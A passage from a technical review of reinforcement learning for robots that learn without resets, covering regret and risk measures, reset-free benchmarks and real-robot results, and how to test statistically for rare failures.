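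The horizon H determines how much of a deviation's effect the measure includes. In Dong and colleagues' simulated service station, repairing a bad reputation takes a dozen fast services. With a horizon of 50 steps, switching permanently to the fast mode looks like a waste of money, so an agent that stays slow has no regret for that deviation. With a horizon of 1,000 steps and little discounting, the switch pays off and the regret becomes positive.

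The remaining objection is that deviation regret does not rank agents. A robot that has knocked over a shelf and blocked all but one route may have less regret than a better robot with every route open, because the first robot has hardly any alternatives left. Bowling and Elelimy accept this, though they think a partial ranking may be possible. They recommend the measure for judging whether an agent adapts well, and concede that comparing agents may still require total reward.

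### Regret in the cellar

The same problem is much more serious in a trap. Suppose the robot from the two-door house chooses the cellar on its first step. With γ = 0.99, the kitchen door would have been worth about 100 more, so the first term in the sum is about 100. Every later term is zero, because no deviation earns any reward in the cellar. The average regret falls to 0.0035 after a day and 0.00001 after a year. The robot's regret is exactly zero if we measure it only from the moment the robot is in the cellar.

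Bowling and Elelimy would say, correctly, that the robot is making the best of its situation. Plaut and colleagues object to any standard that counts such a robot as a success, because a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They measure regret against the mentor's separate life, and by that measure the robot's regret keeps growing.

Plaut and colleagues have the better argument when the question is whether a robot is safe enough to put in a house. The owner wants to know whether the robot will end up in the cellar, and a measure that hardly changes if it does cannot help. But their measure is of little use for monitoring a robot already at work, because the owner never sees what would have happened if the mentor had been acting instead from the start. Using the measure therefore requires a proof in advance, and that proof requires fixed rules and a mentor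 whose behaviour the robot can learn.

Deviation regret is better suited to that later stage. At least for simple deviations over short horizons, a robot's own records might be enough to show, without a model of the house, that it still avoids the left corridor months after the boxes have gone. A manufacturer with many customers could rank two learning programs more directly by assigning them to houses at random and comparing total reward and accidents across all the robots, including those that got stuck.

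In a house with fixed rules and no traps, the choice between the two scoring methods matters less. With a diameter of 1,000, a better position is worth at most 1,000 in reward. Over an undiscounted horizon of 100,000 steps, or about three and a half days, that is at most 0.01 per step. If the robot can represent the optimal policy, deviation regret for that policy then almost equals ordinary regret.

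### Averages and rare disasters

Dynamic regret and deviation regret, like ordinary regret, can hide occasional bad outcomes. A robot that earns 0.6 every day has the same average as one that earns about 0.63 on 95% of days and nothing on the rest. An owner might prefer to judge the robots by their average on their worst 5% of days, which is 0.6 for the steady robot and 0 for the other. Economists call this kind of measure conditional value-at-risk.

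Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that the usual risk measures do not suit an agent that learns forever. They require that the agent be able to calculate its risk from a finite stretch of experience, because its memory is finite, and that new observations never stop influencing its risk assessment and behaviour. Measuring risk at a fixed final date fails because it ignores everything after that date, and moving the date infinitely far away would require infinite memory.

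They also reject nested measures, which calculate today's risk from tomorrow's, tomorrow's from the next day's, and so on. These measures require consistency over time, which Rojas and Lee take to mean that the agent can never change its mind about which of two outcomes is riskier. That reading seems too strict. In the usual definition, today's ranking has to agree with tomorrow's only if tomorrow's would be the same whatever the agent observed, so the agent can still change its ranking in response to new evidence.

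Their alternative, which they call ergodic risk measures, meets both requirements, and they illustrate it with conditional value-at-risk for an agent that maximises average reward. Such a measure could reflect the fact that a robot in the cellar earns nothing, even though its deviation regret approaches zero. But it would do so only after the fall, because a finite record of safe days contains no information about a staircase the robot has never gone near.

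## What robots that learn without resets have achieved

The worst-case bounds imply that the home robot would need many lifetimes to learn its house. In experiments, robots have learned within a few hours to assemble devices, flip objects in a pan and walk. These skills are much narrower than running a household, and the robots usually had help such as demonstrations, resets or human corrections.

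### Learning with few resets

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presented EARL, a benchmark of six simulated tasks for learners that are rarely reset. The tasks include moving a mug, closing a door, inserting a peg and walking to targets in a pen. Ordinary experiments reset the learner every 100 to 1,000 steps, but EARL resets it every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, which for the home robot would mean once every 3.5 to 14 working days.

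EARL scores each learner in two ways.

- The deployment score measures the policy the learner has found. Researchers run that policy from the normal starting state, and the learner gets no data from these trials.
- The continuing score is the average reward per step that the learner collects during its whole training.

For a cleaning robot, the deployment score measures how well it can clean a messy home, and the continuing score measures how clean the home was while it learned. The two scores differ greatly on two of the tasks. The best possible score is 1.

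| Method | Mug: final policy | Mug: during learning | Door: final policy | Door: during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm | 0.32 | 0.012 | 0.00 | 0.373 |
| FBRL, which alternates between doing the task and undoing it | 0.94 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.329 |
| R3L, which alternates between the task and seeking unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.369 |
| VaPRL, which works from easier goals to harder ones | 0.98 | 0.009 | 0.94 | 0.574 |
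| Ordinary algorithm with frequent resets | 0.80 | – | 1.00 | – |

On the door task, FBRL ended with a perfect policy but earned less reward during training than the ordinary algorithm, whose final policy never worked. The robot gets a reward on every step while the door is shut. Once the ordinary algorithm has shut the door, it can keep collecting reward by leaving it shut, so it stops practising. FBRL keeps opening the door to practise and loses reward while the door is open.

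Regret can also be roughly estimated from these scores. An optimal policy would shut the door within a few hundred steps and leave it shut, earning almost 1 per step. VaPRL's regret during training was therefore about 0.43 per step, and FBRL's was about 0.67.

On the peg task, no method with few resets succeeded more than 2% of the time, while the ordinary algorithm with frequent resets always succeeded. Sharma and colleagues suggest that resets keep a learner near the start and the goal. Without resets, the peg got stuck around the goal box, and the walking robot wandered far from its targets. But wandering can make a policy more robust. When the mug task began from random states, the performance of the policy trained with frequent resets fell by 37%, compared with 14% for FBRL and 2% for VaPRL.

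Later methods have done better. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) reports results that match or beat training with frequent resets on both the door and the peg. However, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that EARL still has some resets and does not test whether a learner can keep adapting when its goal changes without warning.

### One attempt at a new task

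*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) allowed no resets during the test. A simulated agent had one life of up to 200,000 steps, about seven working days for the home robot, to complete a task once. It had already practised in a similar world, but the test world had a new feature, such as a strong wind or hurdles on a running track.

The QWALE algorithm gives the agent an extra reward for reaching states that resemble the most valuable ones in its earlier experience. If the wind blows the agent off course, this reward encourages it to return to familiar states from which it can finish. The table totals the results of ten lives in each of four worlds.

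| Method | Tasks completed out of 40 |
|---|---|
| QWALE | 35 |
| GAIL-s, which seeks all familiar states equally | 26 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19 |
| Fine-tuning with a bonus for exploring new states | 15 |

A bonus for novelty did not help overall here, probably because the agent already had useful experience and needed to return to places where that experience applied. In theory, by contrast, optimism helps R-MAX and UCRL2.

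The averages don't show how much results varied between lives. In the windy world, QWALE's median time was 1,700 steps, but its average was 61,000 because two of the ten agents never finished. A robot with one life could therefore finish quickly or never finish.

Chen and colleagues note that their problem is essentially regret minimisation for an agent with prior experience. They also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. For example, they modified the simulated running robot so that it could get up after landing on its back.

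### Calling for a rescue

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) allows for traps that a person can undo, such as a mug falling out of the robot's reach. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot can still recover from its current state. If the predicted chance is below 50%, the robot requests a reset.

At each reset, a person also answers questions about the states since the previous reset. Once the robot enters a trap, every later state is also in the trap, so PAINT can find the moment of entry by binary search. The first question is about the middle state, and each later question is about the middle of the half that contains the entry. A stretch of 25,000 steps takes about 15 questions.

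The robot then learns to avoid the trap, because PAINT gives any action that leads into a trap a lower value than the lowest return the robot could get by staying out of traps.

In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets to learn the mug task and 124 to learn the peg task, about one per 25,000 steps. At that rate, someone would have to reset the home robot slightly more than once per working day. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many resets. MEDAL, an earlier method with no rule for requesting help, used only ten but made no meaningful progress, so a low reset count does not by itself mean that a method succeeded.

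A simulated running robot that could not get up after a fall needed about 750 resets. PAINT used about 8,700 labels on this task, while the comparison safe-learning method needed 3 million, one for each step.

Xie and colleagues prove that PAINT's policy is close to optimal if the classifier's error is small in every state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem limits the loss to 10% of the largest possible value only if that error is at most about 0.0005. Nobody can check the error in states the robot has never visited.

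The classifier may also fail to recognise a new kind of trap, and the robot can then stay stuck for a long time without asking for help. PAINT learns about traps by entering them, which is acceptable if a mug falls on the floor but not if it breaks. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help before it acts in an unfamiliar state, so it can also avoid irreversible damage.

### Learning on real robots

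*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented HIL-SERL, which has become a common baseline for later work. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises, and the person takes over with a hand controller to correct mistakes. A separate program learns from the demonstrations to recognise success, and provides the reward. On average, the resulting policies succeeded about twice as often as policies trained to imitate the same amount of human data, and completed the tasks 1.8 times as fast.

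In HIL-SERL, the robot can explore with random actions because a low-level controller limits its movements during contact. This controller plays a similar role to the initial stable controller in linear control. But each attempt begins from a fresh starting position, so the robot does not learn in one continuous life.

The company Physical Intelligence applies similar ideas to a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Its method, RECAP, repeats these steps (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*).

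1. Run the robot on the task, label each attempt as a success or a failure, and optionally let a person correct mistakes.
2. Train a second network to predict how long the task will take from each situation.
3. Mark each recorded action according to whether it led to faster progress than expected.
4. Train the robot's model on both good and bad actions, with the mark as an extra input. The robot can then act as if every action had to be a good one.

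The company reports that this more than doubled hourly completions of some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. It also reports that one robot made espresso for 13 hours and another folded laundry in a new home for over two hours.

RECAP builds on a mathematical guarantee that the new policy would get at least as much reward as the one that collected the data, if the marks reflected the true value of each action. The new policy might still be far from optimal. In practice, a network only estimates the actions' values, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the robot.

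Two systems from 2026 rely more on the robot's own practice. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) presents FIND, in which the robot chooses what to practise next instead of having the scene reset. For example, a robot that has put a cup in a drawer could practise taking it out. In a six-hour run, people still had to put the scene right 30 times, or once every 12 minutes. At that rate, a home robot practising eight hours a day would need its owner to do this 40 times a day.

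*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) presents ROBO-COP, which learns only from its attempts at assigned tasks. If the robot picks up a cup correctly but drops it later, the system keeps the successful grasp as training data. The system has no separate exploration period, so an update that makes the policy worse can reduce the robot's success at those tasks.

| System | Tasks | What the robot learned from | Reported result |
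|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Assembly and fast handling with one or two arms | Demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections | Near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours |
| RECAP (company's own figures) | Espresso, laundry and boxes | Demonstrations, labelled attempts and human corrections | Failures roughly halved on some of the hardest tasks |
| FIND | Eight tasks in one workspace | Demonstrations and its own practice, with 30 scene recoveries in six hours | Success rose from 55% to 71.9% |
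| ROBO-COP | Three real-world tasks | Successful parts of its own attempts | 50% success, compared with 38.3% for a frozen policy |

In *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), the developers report that another robot model's success rate at packing gift boxes rose from 80% to 90% after it learned from its own attempts.

The successful systems need far less experience than the general bounds suggest. At the home robot's pace, 2.5 hours is 9,000 decisions, less than 1% of what it would need to try every action in every state once. But the theorems concern a learner that starts with almost no knowledge and may face the worst possible house. The successful robots begin with demonstrations or trained models, practise a few tasks, and have people to correct them or restore the scene. They combine recovery, prior knowledge and outside help, the three assumptions that make learning with irreversible mistakes possible.

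### Walking robots

Walking is easier to practise without resets because a robot does not have to undo one step before taking the next. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes a four-legged robot that learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour without manual resets, then adapted to new disturbances within ten minutes. The robot learned a model of its own movements and used it to generate many imagined steps from each real one.

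*Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning* (2025) reports that a six-legged robot learned four to six skills in about an hour, including walking on different slopes and surfaces. Each skill took 10 to 20 minutes. The robot also had to cope with a frozen motor in one leg. The steepest slope, 25 degrees, was beyond its physical ability, so more learning could not help.

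A robot may also have to notice damage without being told. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), researchers halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated walker. The method soon detected the fault, and most performance measures were returning to normal within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. MASTER's test for a decline in reward would need years of data. The walker's fault was sudden and severe, which makes it much easier to detect than slow wear.

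Falls remain a problem for larger robots. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a teacher system protects a humanoid while it learns, detects failures and resets it automatically. This saves human work, but the humanoid still depends on resets. Exploration also causes wear, and *The Open Ant* (2026) recommends designing motors, gearboxes and structural parts to withstand it.

### What the experiments measured

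Experimenters routinely record reward or success, and many also count interventions. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which tests a robot arm on five tasks, measures both during learning and then evaluates the final policies without human help. The separate evaluation matters because a high success rate during learning may be partly due to the person who corrects the robot.

Regret is harder to measure because nobody knows how much reward the optimal policy would earn on a real robot. Even EARL, which first defines its deployment score as a sum of shortfalls from the optimal policy, then drops the optimal policy's value because it is the same for every method. The resulting score can rank the methods, but it does not show how far each is from the best possible performance.

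PAINT replaces ordinary regret with a measure that adds up how far the policy falls short of the optimal one after each human intervention. A robot that learns slowly but rarely needs help can therefore score well. This suits an owner who has little time to help the robot, but the measure ignores how long the robot performs badly between interventions.

A success rate also doesn't measure safety violations or how much of its environment a robot explored. PAINT's labels show when the robot entered a trap, and EARL includes maps of the places that some learners visited. Neither the labels nor the maps prove that a robot will stay safe or explore everything it can safely reach. The theorem for SafeMDP proves both under its assumptions.

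The error bars in EARL and the single-life experiments come from five or ten runs per method. They show the uncertainty in a method's average performance, but they don't show the worst that a single robot might do.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording every attempted update, human reset, use of fallback behaviour and blocked action. A robot may need few resets only because someone has prepared its workspace or a backup controller keeps intervening. For a home robot, researchers should also count broken objects and repairs, because a success rate counts a broken glass and a late delivery as the same kind of failure.

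### Testing for rare failures

If a robot fails each trial independently with probability p, the probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures occur in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n for large n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
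| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect record in 300 trials therefore supports only the claim that the robot fails less than 1% of the time. A robot with a failure rate just under 1% that runs twenty errands a day could still fail about 70 times a year.

*RL-100* (2025) reports 100% success on eight robot tasks and a seven-hour deployment in a shopping mall without retraining. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials per task. The same is true of Physical Intelligence's 13 hours of making espresso. If each drink took three minutes, the robot would have made 260 drinks, and even a perfect record would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1.2%.

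Showing that serious accidents are rare takes much longer tests. To support a claim of less than one serious accident per ten years of service, engineers need about 30 robot-years without a serious accident. A fleet of 96 robots, the number in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), could collect that much experience in under four months.

However, the calculation assumes that trials are independent and represent the conditions in which the robot will work. Roy and colleagues stress that data from the physical world rarely meet such assumptions. If engineers run 30 trials in each of ten homes, and the robot either always succeeds or always fails in a given home, the 300 trials provide only ten independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%. If all ten homes have dry floors, the test also does not measure how the robot performs on wet ones.

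Learning during the test causes a further problem because the robot's policy changes. A test without failures still puts an upper bound on the average failure rate of the policies used during the test, but not on the failure rate of the next policy. For example, a robot that fails on 0.1% of errands has a 74% chance of completing a 300-errand test without a failure, but a bad update after the last errand could then raise its failure rate to 20%. Learning similarly undermines the conformal guarantee for robots that ask for help.

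Engineers can avoid this by freezing each version and testing it before release. But a single home robot that runs twenty errands a day and gets weekly updates completes only 140 errands per version. The manufacturer would need more robots or less frequent updates to reach 300 trials.

Testing many versions also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. A policy with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If engineers test 20 such versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance at about 5%, they would have to require about 600 failure-free trials of each version.
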